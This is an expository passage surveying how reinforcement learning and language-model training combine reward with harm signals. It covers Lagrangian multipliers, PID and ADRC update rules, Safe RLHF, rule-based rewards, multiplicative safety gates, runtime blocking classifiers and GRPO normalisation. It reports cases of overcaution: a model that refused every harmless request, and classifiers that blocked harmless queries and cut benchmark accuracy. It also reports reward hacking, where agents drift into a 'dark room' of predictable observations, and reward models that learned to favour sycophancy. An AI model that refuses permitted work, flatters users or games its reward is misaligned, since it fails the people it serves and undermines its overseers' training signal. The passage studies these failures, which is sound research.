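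A lower average cost can come with more frequent violations. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a multiplier to an agent whose network no longer changes after training. The multiplier starts at zero on each new task and adjusts after every episode. In a running task with a hidden speed limit, the modified agent had a lower average cost than the original but went over its budget more often, in 15.8% of episodes instead of 12.3%. Each violation was about 13 units instead of 20. In another running task, the modified agent broke its budget about half as often, but by twice as much each time. Average cost alone therefore doesn't show which agent is safer, because that depends on whether damage grows in proportion to the excess or happens as soon as the budget is broken.

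Learned penalty weights can also be combined with a veto. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) studies a simulated mobile network in which every base station has an energy budget and every user has a budget for being switched between stations. These budgets must hold on every run. Learned weights, one for each station and one for each user, encourage the agents to spread their use of the budgets over time. A separate mask removes any action that would exceed a budget. The mask keeps the agents within budget even if the weights are somewhat wrong, although an agent that uses too much early may have nothing left for the end of the run.

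### What 2,480 training runs found

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) published the largest systematic test of multipliers in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which they expanded in March 2026. They used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a common set of simulated robot tasks. In four, a small robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four, a legged or crawling body moves forward under a speed limit.

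For each task, they first trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds for each, to measure how much reward is achievable at each level of cost. They then compared three ways of meeting a given cost limit: the best fixed multiplier from the first stage, the standard update rule, and a PID rule, which also reacts to the latest cost. They tested each method at two limits per task, again with ten seeds. The first stage took 2,000 runs and the comparison took 480, with each run lasting 35 million steps.

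The right multiplier varied widely with the task and the cost limit. At a cost limit of 25, it was 0.73 in a task where the robot pushes a box and 4.33 in one where it presses buttons. Tightening the limit to 10 raised the multiplier for the button task to 7.95. The researchers rescaled every task so that reward and cost influence the policy equally at a multiplier of 1, so units alone don't explain these differences.

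No method was best across all 16 combinations of task and limit. The standard rule gave the highest reward within the limit in seven, the PID rule in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining one, all three methods exceeded the limit.

| Task and cost limit | Fixed multiplier: reward (cost) | Standard rule: reward (cost) | PID rule: reward (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, limit 10 | 5.80 (8.49) | 6.62 (9.06) | 22.34 (27.47) |
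| PointGoal1, limit 25 | 23.80 (25.48) | 22.83 (25.52) | 24.73 (30.84) |
| PointCircle1, limit 10 | 43.42 (3.91) | 42.43 (9.61) | 41.30 (4.10) |
| PointCircle1, limit 25 | 45.16 (4.75) | 41.80 (19.94) | 46.10 (23.37) |
| PointButton1, limit 25 | 3.79 (14.11) | 5.59 (26.73) | 5.41 (24.85) |

In PointGoal1, where the robot drives to a target past hazards, the PID rule earned more than three times as much reward as the other methods at a cost limit of 10, but only by incurring nearly three times the permitted cost. It was the only method that exceeded the limit, and a comparison based on reward alone would have favoured it.

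Over all 16 combinations, the average cost exceeded the limit four times under the standard rule, by at most 11%, and seven times under the PID rule. This is weaker evidence against PID control than it looks, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting. The part of it that accumulates past violations had a gain of 0.0001, compared with a step size of 0.035 for the standard rule, so the PID multiplier may have risen too slowly for the tighter limit. All the main results also come from one learning algorithm, and a small trial with another gave a different trade-off between reward and cost.

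Averaging over ten seeds also hides failures. In PointGoal1, with a cost limit of 10, the standard rule's average cost was 9.06 with a standard deviation of 2.46 across seeds, so some individual agents very probably broke the limit. The researchers ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they care about.

### Faster and steadier updates

The standard rule makes the multiplier oscillate because the rule responds only to accumulated violations. The multiplier keeps rising while the constraint is violated, so by the time the agent has changed its behaviour, the multiplier is too high and takes a while to come down. Engineers call this kind of rule integral control and know the same oscillation from heating systems and autopilots.

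Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed the standard engineering remedy. A PID rule sets the multiplier to

λ = max(0, K_P · (current excess) + K_I · (accumulated excess) + K_D · (latest rise in cost)).

The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the weights on the current excess, the accumulated excess and the latest rise in cost. Suppose the limit is 10, the cost has just risen from 12 to 18, and the accumulated excess is 20. With all three gains at 0.1, the multiplier is 0.8 + 2.0 + 0.6 = 3.4. If the cost then falls to 9, the current excess is −1, the accumulated excess is 19 and there is no rise, so the multiplier drops to 1.8. With the accumulated term alone, the multiplier would have dropped only from 2.0 to 1.9. The other two terms make the multiplier rise and fall sooner, and they reduced oscillation in Stooke and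 colleagues' experiments, but the designer then has three gains to tune.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds two more ideas from control engineering, based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). Its rule sets a temporary limit that starts at the agent's current cost and gradually tightens to the final limit. If the cost starts at 60 and is steady, the final limit is 25 and the tightening rate is 0.1, the temporary limit is about 51 after 10 units of time and 26 after 50. The rule also estimates how much the cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier, such as noise or a sudden change in policy, and corrects for that drift.

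In a task where a simulated racing car drives to a goal, agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm, violated the limit during 81% of training under the standard rule, 72% under PID and 47% under ADRC. With another algorithm, TD3, ADRC improved the rate only slightly, to 71%, compared with 75% under the standard rule and 73% under PID. Removing either of ADRC's two additions made results worse. ADRC is also sensitive to its settings. Varying one gain from 0.01 to 1 moved the violation rate from 20% to 70%, although even the worst of these results beat PID in the same test. The agents still spent much of their training above the limit, and gradual tightening permits some of that by design. This may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a real road, where each violation is a collision or near miss.

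### A different price in each state

A single multiplier gives the penalty the same weight in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes an agent too cautious in safe places and lets it take too many risks near hazards. If the limit has to hold from every starting state, each state needs its own multiplier. A continuous world has infinitely many states, so a neural network has to predict the multiplier from the state.

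Networks that set a separate multiplier for each state tend to be even less stable than a single multiplier, partly because they generalise. When training raises the penalty at the edge of an obstacle, it also raises it in the safe area nearby, and the agent starts avoiding both. The network can also forget a penalty, because once the agent has learned to stay away from an obstacle, it collects little new data there. Training on other states can then erase the penalty, and the agent drifts back.

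Jiaming Zhang and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which acts immediately while the multiplier is still adjusting. They also calculate what each multiplier should be after the update and train the multiplier network to reproduce those values, instead of nudging its parameters in the direction of the violation. Across eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, their agents had the best overall balance of reward and safety, and training was visibly steadier than with an ordinary multiplier network. As the robot's speed increased, the area of high multipliers around an obstacle grew, which matches the longer braking distance.

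The proof that the method converges assumes that reward is a concave function of the policy, that harm is a convex one, and that the network can represent the multipliers exactly. Deep learning generally doesn't satisfy these conditions, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof. The method allowed a small amount of predicted harm, 0.1 by default, because a limit of zero made the agents too conservative.

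### Several limits at once

With several detectors, each limit has its own multiplier and the same rule updates them all, but the multipliers interact. Suppose a second detector also scores deleting backups at 1 and deleting temporary files at 0, with a limit of 0.2. Keeping the first detector within its limit of 0.1 also keeps the second below 0.2, so the second multiplier falls to zero and the first settles around 4. If both limits are 0.1, only the sum of the two multipliers matters, so 4 and 0 work as well as 2 and 2. A detector may therefore be useful even when its multiplier is zero, since another limit may already restrict the same behaviour.

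An agent that learns one long-run value for reward minus penalties also has to relearn it whenever a multiplier changes a lot. Girstl and colleagues avoid this with an agent that separately learns where each action tends to lead and what reward and unweighted penalty each step brings. It applies the multipliers only when it picks an action. In a small navigation world, the agent could adapt to relocated hazards after only a few interactions, because it had to update its penalty predictions but not its predictions of where actions lead.

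Some combinations of limits are impossible to meet. If the agent that watches two regions had to spend 60% of its time in each, no policy would succeed. At least one requirement would always be falling behind, and with a step size of 1 the sum of the two multipliers would grow by at least 0.2 per step without end. Paternain and colleagues note that, in general, an infeasible problem corresponds to an infinite multiplier. Once the multipliers are large, the task reward no longer affects the agent's choices, and the agent just moves back and forth between the two regions.

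Learned detectors make this more likely, because they rarely give a harmless action a score of exactly zero. In the original disk example, deleting temporary files scored 0.05 for data loss and asking the owner scored 0.01. Engineers might limit the average score to zero to obtain a veto, but no action meets that limit, so the weight rises after every round. When the weight passes 100, the agent stops deleting temporary files and only asks the owner, yet the weight keeps rising. If engineers notice the problem when the weight is 500 and relax the limit to 0.1, the weight falls by only 0.09 per round at a step size of 1. The agent would go on asking for about 4,400 more rounds before it deleted a temporary file.

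Software therefore often caps the multipliers. Spoor and colleagues, for example, capped their PID multiplier at 100. A cap keeps training stable, but if two incompatible limits both push their multipliers to the same cap, the agent weighs one unit of each cost equally, even though nobody chose that weighting and the two costs may not be in comparable units. A multiplier that stays at its cap is a useful warning that the limits conflict or that the detector never scores low enough.

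### Where the value judgement goes

In constrained reinforcement learning, a detector's veto weight is a learned multiplier that depends on how much reward the agent gains by causing a harm, not on how bad the harm is. The multiplier changes with that gain to keep the amount of harm fixed. In the two-action example, any limit between 0 and 1 gives the same multiplier, 4, because the agent gains 4 by deleting backups. If the reward for deleting them rose from 10 to 20, the multiplier would have to rise to 14. The agent would delete backups 12 more times in a row while the multiplier caught up, and would then go back to deleting them one time in ten. With a hand-set penalty of 4, it would delete them every time after the reward rose.

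Designers still have to judge how much harm to accept, but they express that judgement by setting limits. Paternain and colleagues consider limits often much simpler to specify than weights, and for many harms that seems right. People can discuss whether one deletion in ten is acceptable more easily than whether a lost backup should subtract 4 units of reward. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) trained a six-legged robot to stand up using no task reward, only requirements such as a final position within a millimetre of the target, no contact between body and floor, and no leg swinging faster than 2 radians per second. The multipliers balanced the requirements automatically, and the robot learned to stand, while five hand-designed reward functions failed. The researchers don't claim that no reward function could work. They still had to choose the requirements,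 but these were easier to state and check than a reward function.

Spoor and colleagues observe that researchers often set the limits in published experiments arbitrarily. In their own experiments, raising the limit from 10 to 25 in PointGoal1 more than tripled the reward under the standard rule, from 6.62 to 22.83, but the same change made almost no difference in PointCircle1. They recommend testing at least one limit where reward is sensitive to cost and one where it isn't.

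Halving a detector's scores loosens a limit just as it loosens a veto. If deleting backups scored 0.5 instead of 1, a limit of 0.1 would let the agent delete them a fifth of the time, and the training record would show full compliance. False alarms tighten the limit. If deleting backups scored 1 but deleting temporary files scored 0.05 instead of 0, the harmless action would use up part of the allowance, and the agent could delete backups only about 5% of the time.

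A cap on the multiplier can also let the agent exceed its budget, because staying within the budget may require a multiplier above the cap. Kwon and colleagues set their cap at the largest tested value that kept the agent's reward on training tasks above 75% of what it earned with no multiplier.

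## How do language models combine several harm signals?

One can treat a language model as an agent whose state is the conversation so far and whose action is its next response. Task value is then the response's helpfulness, and harm detectors score the text for content such as dangerous instructions or hate speech. Developers can use those scores to train the model, to block text after deployment, or both.

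### One reward for everything

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model R then learns to give each response a number so that

P(first preferred) = σ(R(first) − R(second)),

where σ is the compressing function introduced earlier. A difference of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that a person prefers the first response. The developer trains the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is the language model as it was before this stage.

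If people judge helpfulness and harmlessness together, the comparisons in the dataset determine how R trades one off against the other. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a first training run at OpenAI on human safety comparisons, after which the model refused every harmless request in the test. The data contained too few examples of raters ranking refusals of harmless requests low, so the model had not learned that refusing has a downside.

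Raters also find it harder to judge helpfulness and safety together. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) found that raters agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but 61.7% on a single overall preference.

### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues trained two models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Raters checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learned from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that harmful responses score above zero and harmless ones below. Because one cost model covers all 14 categories, any trade-off it makes between, say, privacy and violence is still hidden inside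 it.

The researchers wanted the cost to stay at or below zero for every response, which would have given the harm signal a veto. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they used a learned multiplier to limit the average cost instead. The harm signal therefore acts as a penalty, and only during training. Because harmless responses have negative costs, they can offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 have an average cost of 0.

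Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, fell from 53.1% to 2.5% on the test prompts. The multiplier can't be credited with the whole drop, because each round also added new preference data, and from the second round on the researchers searched for prompts that exposed remaining failures. They also compared the multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 came closer but still did worse than the multiplier when the language model GPT-4 judged the responses. Multipliers did better here than in the robot tasks that Spoor and colleagues studied, but Spoor's group chose the best of 25 fixed weights for its comparison. Here the researchers tested no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so they may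 have missed a good one.

### Changing the limit, the penalty or the detector

Several later methods keep the separate reward and cost models. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the scheme to models that handle images as well as text. It also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, where λ is the multiplier, so at λ = 9 helpfulness has 10% of the weight and harm 90%. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three other successors. HC-RLHF requires the cost limit to hold with high statistical confidence, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model frozen and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text, using the harm signal as a penalty.

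Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, attribute many of Safe RLHF's errors to its cost model. Ranking forces the model to score one of two harmless responses higher than the other. The safety labels should keep both scores below zero, but k responses to a prompt produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons and only k labels. With ten responses, the 45 comparisons can outweigh the 10 labels and push a harmless response's score above zero. The cost model also reacted to individual words, and rated a reply that only advised calling a locksmith as unsafe.

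Pandit and colleagues trained a replacement for the original cost model on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. On 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, the replacement passed 786, and human experts judged 714 of those safe. The original passed 94, of which 86 were safe. About 91% of the responses each model passed were therefore safe, but the original wrongly flagged at least 628 safe ones. The prompts came from the team's own dataset, which probably favours the replacement, and Dai and colleagues had measured about 86% accuracy for their cost models on their own data. Dai's group had also tried a plain safety classifier as the cost signal and found that it improved harmlessness much less than the combined model. The quality of the labels may matter more than the choice between labels and rankings.

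The second change is to the penalty. Pandit and colleagues replace the multiplier with a fixed weight λ that applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit d:

maximise J_R − λ · max(J_C − d, 0),

where J_R is the average reward and J_C the average cost. In the two-action disk example, the right multiplier of 4 left the agent indifferent. With the new rule, any fixed λ above 4 makes deleting backups exactly 10% of the time the best policy.

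Their theorem states that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if the weight λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. For a maximum reward of 10 and an excess of 0.1, a weight of 100 is enough. This assumes rewards between 0 and R_max. If rewards can go as low as −R_max, the possible gain from harm doubles, and so does the weight needed. In practice the researchers chose a moderate weight by trial. Human raters preferred their model to Safe RLHF's in about 59% of comparisons on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win. The two models differ in both the detector and the penalty rule, so these figures don't show how much each change contributed.

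### Hard and soft objectives

A language model trained with a multiplier can swing between too much caution and too little, as the disk agent did, but the developer releases only one version, usually the last. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) try to make that version reliable.

Their method accepts any number of objectives. Soft objectives, such as conciseness, enter a sum with weights that add up to 1. Each hard objective, such as harmlessness, has to reach a minimum average and gets its own multiplier. The total score of a response is

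S = Σ wₖRₖ + Σ λⱼRⱼ,

where the first sum covers the soft objectives and the second the hard ones, measured from their minimums. For given multipliers, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(S/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here β is the weight on staying close to the reference model. A hard objective is therefore still a penalty. With β = 0.5, lowering S by 1 cuts a response's probability relative to the others to 14% of what it was, and lowering S by 5 cuts it to about 0.005%, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

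The algorithm is "optimistic" in that it corrects each update using a prediction of where the policy and multipliers are heading. In the experiments, the multiplier's update uses 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁ instead of gₜ, the current excess over the limit. If the excess falls from 8 to 5, the multiplier rises as if the excess were only 2, so its rise slows before it overshoots. Summed over training, these values amount to the accumulated excess plus one extra copy of the current excess. The method therefore works much like the proportional and integral terms of the PID rule, applied to the logarithm of the multiplier.

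Li and colleagues prove that the final policy and multipliers converge to the ideal ones, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The proof assumes bounded scores, Slater's condition, a reference model that gives every response at least a minimum probability, and a policy that can take any form. For a neural network, they prove only that training ends near the best policy the network can represent, at a distance that depends on the errors in each update.

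In a toy problem with two responses, the more useful response could appear at most 30% of the time. The optimistic method settled on the right policy, while the standard method kept oscillating. The researchers then trained Alpaca-7B using Dai and colleagues' published reward and cost models for one soft objective and one hard one. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make standard training unstable. The optimistic method met the safety limit and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety.

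This is good evidence that the method tolerates badly chosen step sizes, but a well-tuned multiplier might have done equally well. The same learned models supplied the training signal and graded the results, so the grades could not reveal mistakes in the cost model. The experiment also updated the language model with ordinary PPO, without the predicted policy step that the proof relies on.

### Weights fitted to many small rules

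OpenAI's rule-based rewards replace the single harm score with many narrow ones. Mu and colleagues split a written policy into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a response apologises, criticises the user or complies with the request. A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. Between 18 and 23 features of this sort enter the reward, depending on whether the right reaction is a firm refusal, a gentler refusal or an answer:

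total reward = helpfulness reward + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where φᵢ is a feature and wᵢ its weight. Unwanted features act as penalties and wanted ones as bonuses, in training only.

To set the weights, the researchers generated four responses of known quality for each of 6,700 prompts. For a request the model should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two clumsy ones and one response with the forbidden content. They then fitted the weights so that, as far as possible, the better response in each pair scored at least 1 point higher than the worse one.

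Suppose the helpfulness model scores a forbidden answer 3 and a refusal 1, and the grader gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02 of containing forbidden content. If this is the only feature, the refusal wins by 1 when the penalty weight is 3/0.93, or about 3.2. If the helpfulness model favoured the forbidden answer by 5 instead of 2, the weight would need to be about 6.5. As with a multiplier, the weight needed depends on how much reward the harmful answer earns.

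The researchers compared the result with a model trained only for helpfulness and with one trained on human safety comparisons that they had repaired. Human evaluators judged the responses to 353 prompts.

| Training | Free of unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
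| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-based rewards had the highest combined score, but that score counts a percentage point of unsafe content about as heavily as a percentage point of needless refusals. Someone who considers unsafe content much worse could prefer training on human data. On 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection of conversations, an automated check found unsafe content in 4.0% of responses after rule-based training and 0.2% after training on human data.

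The grader's errors also carry over to the model. The largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly, and the smallest judged 44% correctly. Models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests.

### How much the combining rule matters

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) used a language model's comparisons of pairs of responses to train a separate preference model for each of twelve principles, such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). Williams then kept these preference models fixed and varied the rule for combining their scores to train the target model.

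Different rules for combining scores can rank the same responses differently. Suppose a detailed response scores 0.9 for both helpfulness and accuracy but 0.2 for harmlessness, while a cautious one scores 0.6 on all three.

| Rule | Detailed response | Cautious response | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted average | 0.67 | 0.60 | Detailed |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.60 | Detailed |
| Worst score | 0.20 | 0.60 | Cautious |
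| Average minus variance | 0.56 | 0.60 | Cautious |
| Cube root of the product | 0.55 | 0.60 | Cautious |

Williams also tested a lower quantile, which uses the lowest third of the scores, and a softened version of the worst score. Every rule beat a single preference model by a clear margin, but the differences between the rules were too small to distinguish from noise. The comparison between rules used GPT-2-medium, a very small model by current standards, and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

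This result is weaker evidence than it looks that the choice of rule doesn't matter. Many of the twelve signals were correlated, and when they agree, every rule picks the same response. The rules differ when one signal is much worse than the rest, and an average win rate over ordinary conversations barely reflects such cases. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) still warn in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that a weighted sum may not capture the behaviour people want.

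When Williams fitted the weighted sum to human preferences, sycophancy was the only principle to receive a negative weight, because people had preferred the more sycophantic responses. With separate signals, a developer can see this and set the weight to zero without collecting new data, whereas a single reward model trained on the same preferences would have learned to reward flattery without the developer noticing.

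### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a gate for GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned to decide from the request whether to answer fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, instead score the response, using one learned score for helpfulness, h, and one for safety, s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h · s.

A response with a severe violation gets s = 0, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. Because h is never negative, this gate avoids the earlier problem with negative task values.

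The product also has an effect close to a veto. Since helpfulness h is at most 1, a response's reward can't exceed its safety score. If a safe alternative has a helpfulness of 0.6, a response with a safety score below 0.6 can't get a higher reward. But if the only safe alternative is a bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1, a fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.2 gets the higher reward. The threshold therefore depends on how helpful the safe alternative is. The helpfulness score also rewards indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting safer options, which raises the value of the safe alternative and so raises the threshold.

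Like the penalties, this gate acts only in training, so it makes unsafe responses less likely but doesn't block them. In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for a model given refusal training. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. The new model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses. The new method also changed the example responses that the model imitated before reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests the whole training recipe rather than multiplication alone.

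GPT-5 did better than its predecessor o3 by similar margins, though the two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts about biological risks, automated grading rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

### Classifiers that block text

Developers can supplement training with a veto at run time. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check conversations with its Claude models and block text about, for example, making chemical or biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adds about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

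Most of the saving comes from using two stages, as in the Claude Code classifier. Here the first stage is a probe, a simple detector that uses the numbers Claude computes while generating text. A false alarm from the probe wastes only some computation, so Anthropic can set a low threshold for flagging text.

A classifier with a low average false alarm rate can still have a high rate in particular fields. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports false alarms on 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test but on 26% of those from a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms.

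The rate also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company used a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch, and deliberately blocked many requests it knew were probably harmless. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that the classifiers trigger in under 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with 0.05%, because it counts whole sessions and includes justified blocks.

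The system sends a blocked request to a less capable model, or pauses the conversation if the user has turned this fallback off. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.2% to 55.6% with the classifiers active. Anthropic has since narrowed what its biology classifier blocks, as its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes.

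### Separating what is permitted from what is useful

A classifier that blocks text gives the model little guidance on what to do instead. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that gives the agent a set of permitted actions before it chooses. A moral module determines which types of action are permissible, and a decision module picks the most useful action among them. The harm signal acts as a veto at run time, when a guard checks the chosen action before it happens. If the guard rejects the action, it can request another decision or propose an alternative.

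The moral module uses explicit logical rules instead of a learned score. Each rule links a fact to a type of action, and some rules take priority over others. In the paper's example, an AI therapist has a rule to protect private data. A patient reveals where they are going and that they intend to hurt themselves. The therapist follows the rule by keeping the location private, so it does nothing. A human adviser objects that it should have reported the danger, and the module adds a rule to report it that takes priority over the privacy rule.

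Suppose the patient then asks the therapist not to intervene. A rule to respect patients' wishes conflicts with the rule to report danger, and neither has priority. The moral module permits both actions, and the decision module chooses between them. If it decides to report by telephone, the guard can still block the call when the number does not belong to an emergency service.

The rules make the agent's reasons for acting easy to see and correct. But as the example shows, when they don't resolve a conflict, the module responsible for usefulness does, and it may consider only task value. The guard doesn't prevent this, because both actions are permitted. The team has built proof-of-concept versions for reinforcement learning and for language models, but hasn't yet evaluated the full architecture, including how much task performance it loses.

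## How does one detector come to dominate or be suppressed?

One harm detector can drive most of the agent's behaviour while another has no effect, even when designers give them equal weights or thresholds. With penalties, this usually happens because some scores vary much more than others. With vetoes, it usually happens because some detectors raise more false alarms. A detector can also lose influence during training as the agent, the multipliers and sometimes the detector itself change.

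### Signals on different scales

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm gives each response an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / spread of the rewards in the group,

where the spread is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely. With several rewards, developers usually add them up first and then divide the total by its spread.

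Suppose the task reward has a spread of 10, the harm signal has a spread of 0.5, and the two vary independently. Their total has a spread of √(10² + 0.5²), or about 10.01. After dividing by that spread, the task reward varies by about 1 unit and the harm signal by about 0.05, so the task reward determines nearly every update. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the largest-scale reward makes up 91% of the total's variance (the square of its spread).

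The 20 to 1 imbalance was already in the sum before the division, but the division makes the harm signal's strength depend on the prompt. If every response in a group earns the same task reward, the only spread left is the 0.5 from the harm detector, and dividing by it raises the harm signal from 0.05 to 1.

A very small reward can take over training in this way. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. They earned 10 for completing a task and a tiny reward for getting better at predicting their next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the spread came from the prediction reward. Its coefficient λ then cancelled out, because

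(λs − λs̄) / (λσ) = (s − s̄) / σ,

where s is the prediction score, s̄ its average and σ its spread. Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced advantages of similar size, and all three agents ended up completing at most 1% of tasks. They had settled into behaviour that made the next observation easy to predict. Without the division by the spread, the agent did as well as one with no prediction reward. A small harm penalty could have the same effect, because an agent that keeps failing at its task may still be able to lower its harm score by doing nothing.

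### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a remedy, starting from an example with two answers and two rewards, each reward worth 0 or 1. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one reward, the totals are (0, 1). If the second earns both rewards, the totals are (0, 2). GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, so satisfying both requirements produces no stronger signal than satisfying one.

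GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them. Totals of (0, 1) still give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, but (0, 2) now gives −1.41 and 1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. In the example with spreads of 10 and 0.5, normalising each reward gives both signals a spread of 1 before the designer's weights apply.

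The researchers first tested GDPO on calling software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct format. Over five runs with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. They then rewarded another small model for correct mathematics and for answers of at most 4,000 tokens (word pieces). Before training, this model scored 29.8% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its score fell to 23.1% after GRPO but was almost unchanged after GDPO, at 29.4%. GDPO also cut the share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5%.

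Other groups have also reported gains, though none of their tests used a harm detector. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports an average improvement of about 2% over GRPO on questions about images. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), GDPO raised an image generator's scores for both faithfulness to the prompt and visual appeal, whereas training on either reward alone lowered the other score. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding rewards first also hides trade-offs between continuous scores. With the other responses held fixed, a response that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety gets the same advantage as one that scores 0.5 for both, which is a fault only if the designer wanted something other than the sum.

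Hu and colleagues instead keep the plain sum and divide it by a number based on the correlations between rewards. With this method, their largest model solved 24.1% of a set of programming problems, compared with 15.8% under GRPO and 16.2% under GDPO. However, dividing the sum doesn't change the ratio between the rewards, so a harm signal that varies a twentieth as much as the task reward remains a twentieth as strong.

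### What separate normalisation gets wrong

Dividing a nearly constant signal by its spread magnifies noise. Suppose a harm detector scores four responses to a harmless question at 0.010, 0.010, 0.010 and 0.012. Normalisation turns these into −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give the same result, so the model learns to avoid the fourth response as strongly as a clearly harmful one, even though the difference of 0.002 is meaningless.

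*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given level of noise, the error in a GRPO update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a learned reward model and found that leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the reward raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on a test of general instructions and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing. Leaving it out made no difference in mathematics, where the rewards were exact right-or-wrong scores.

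The usual safeguard is to add a small constant to the spread before dividing. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.0001, which would shrink the meaningless difference in the example by only 9%. A constant of 0.05 would shrink that difference by 98% but the clear harm by only 9%. Designers could therefore set the constant close to the size of the detector's typical error.

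Olaleye and colleagues also prove that GDPO changes the objective by weighting each reward by the inverse of its standard deviation on each prompt. This hardly matters for yes-or-no rewards in groups of four, because any nonzero standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58. It matters more for continuous scores, which most learned harm detectors produce.

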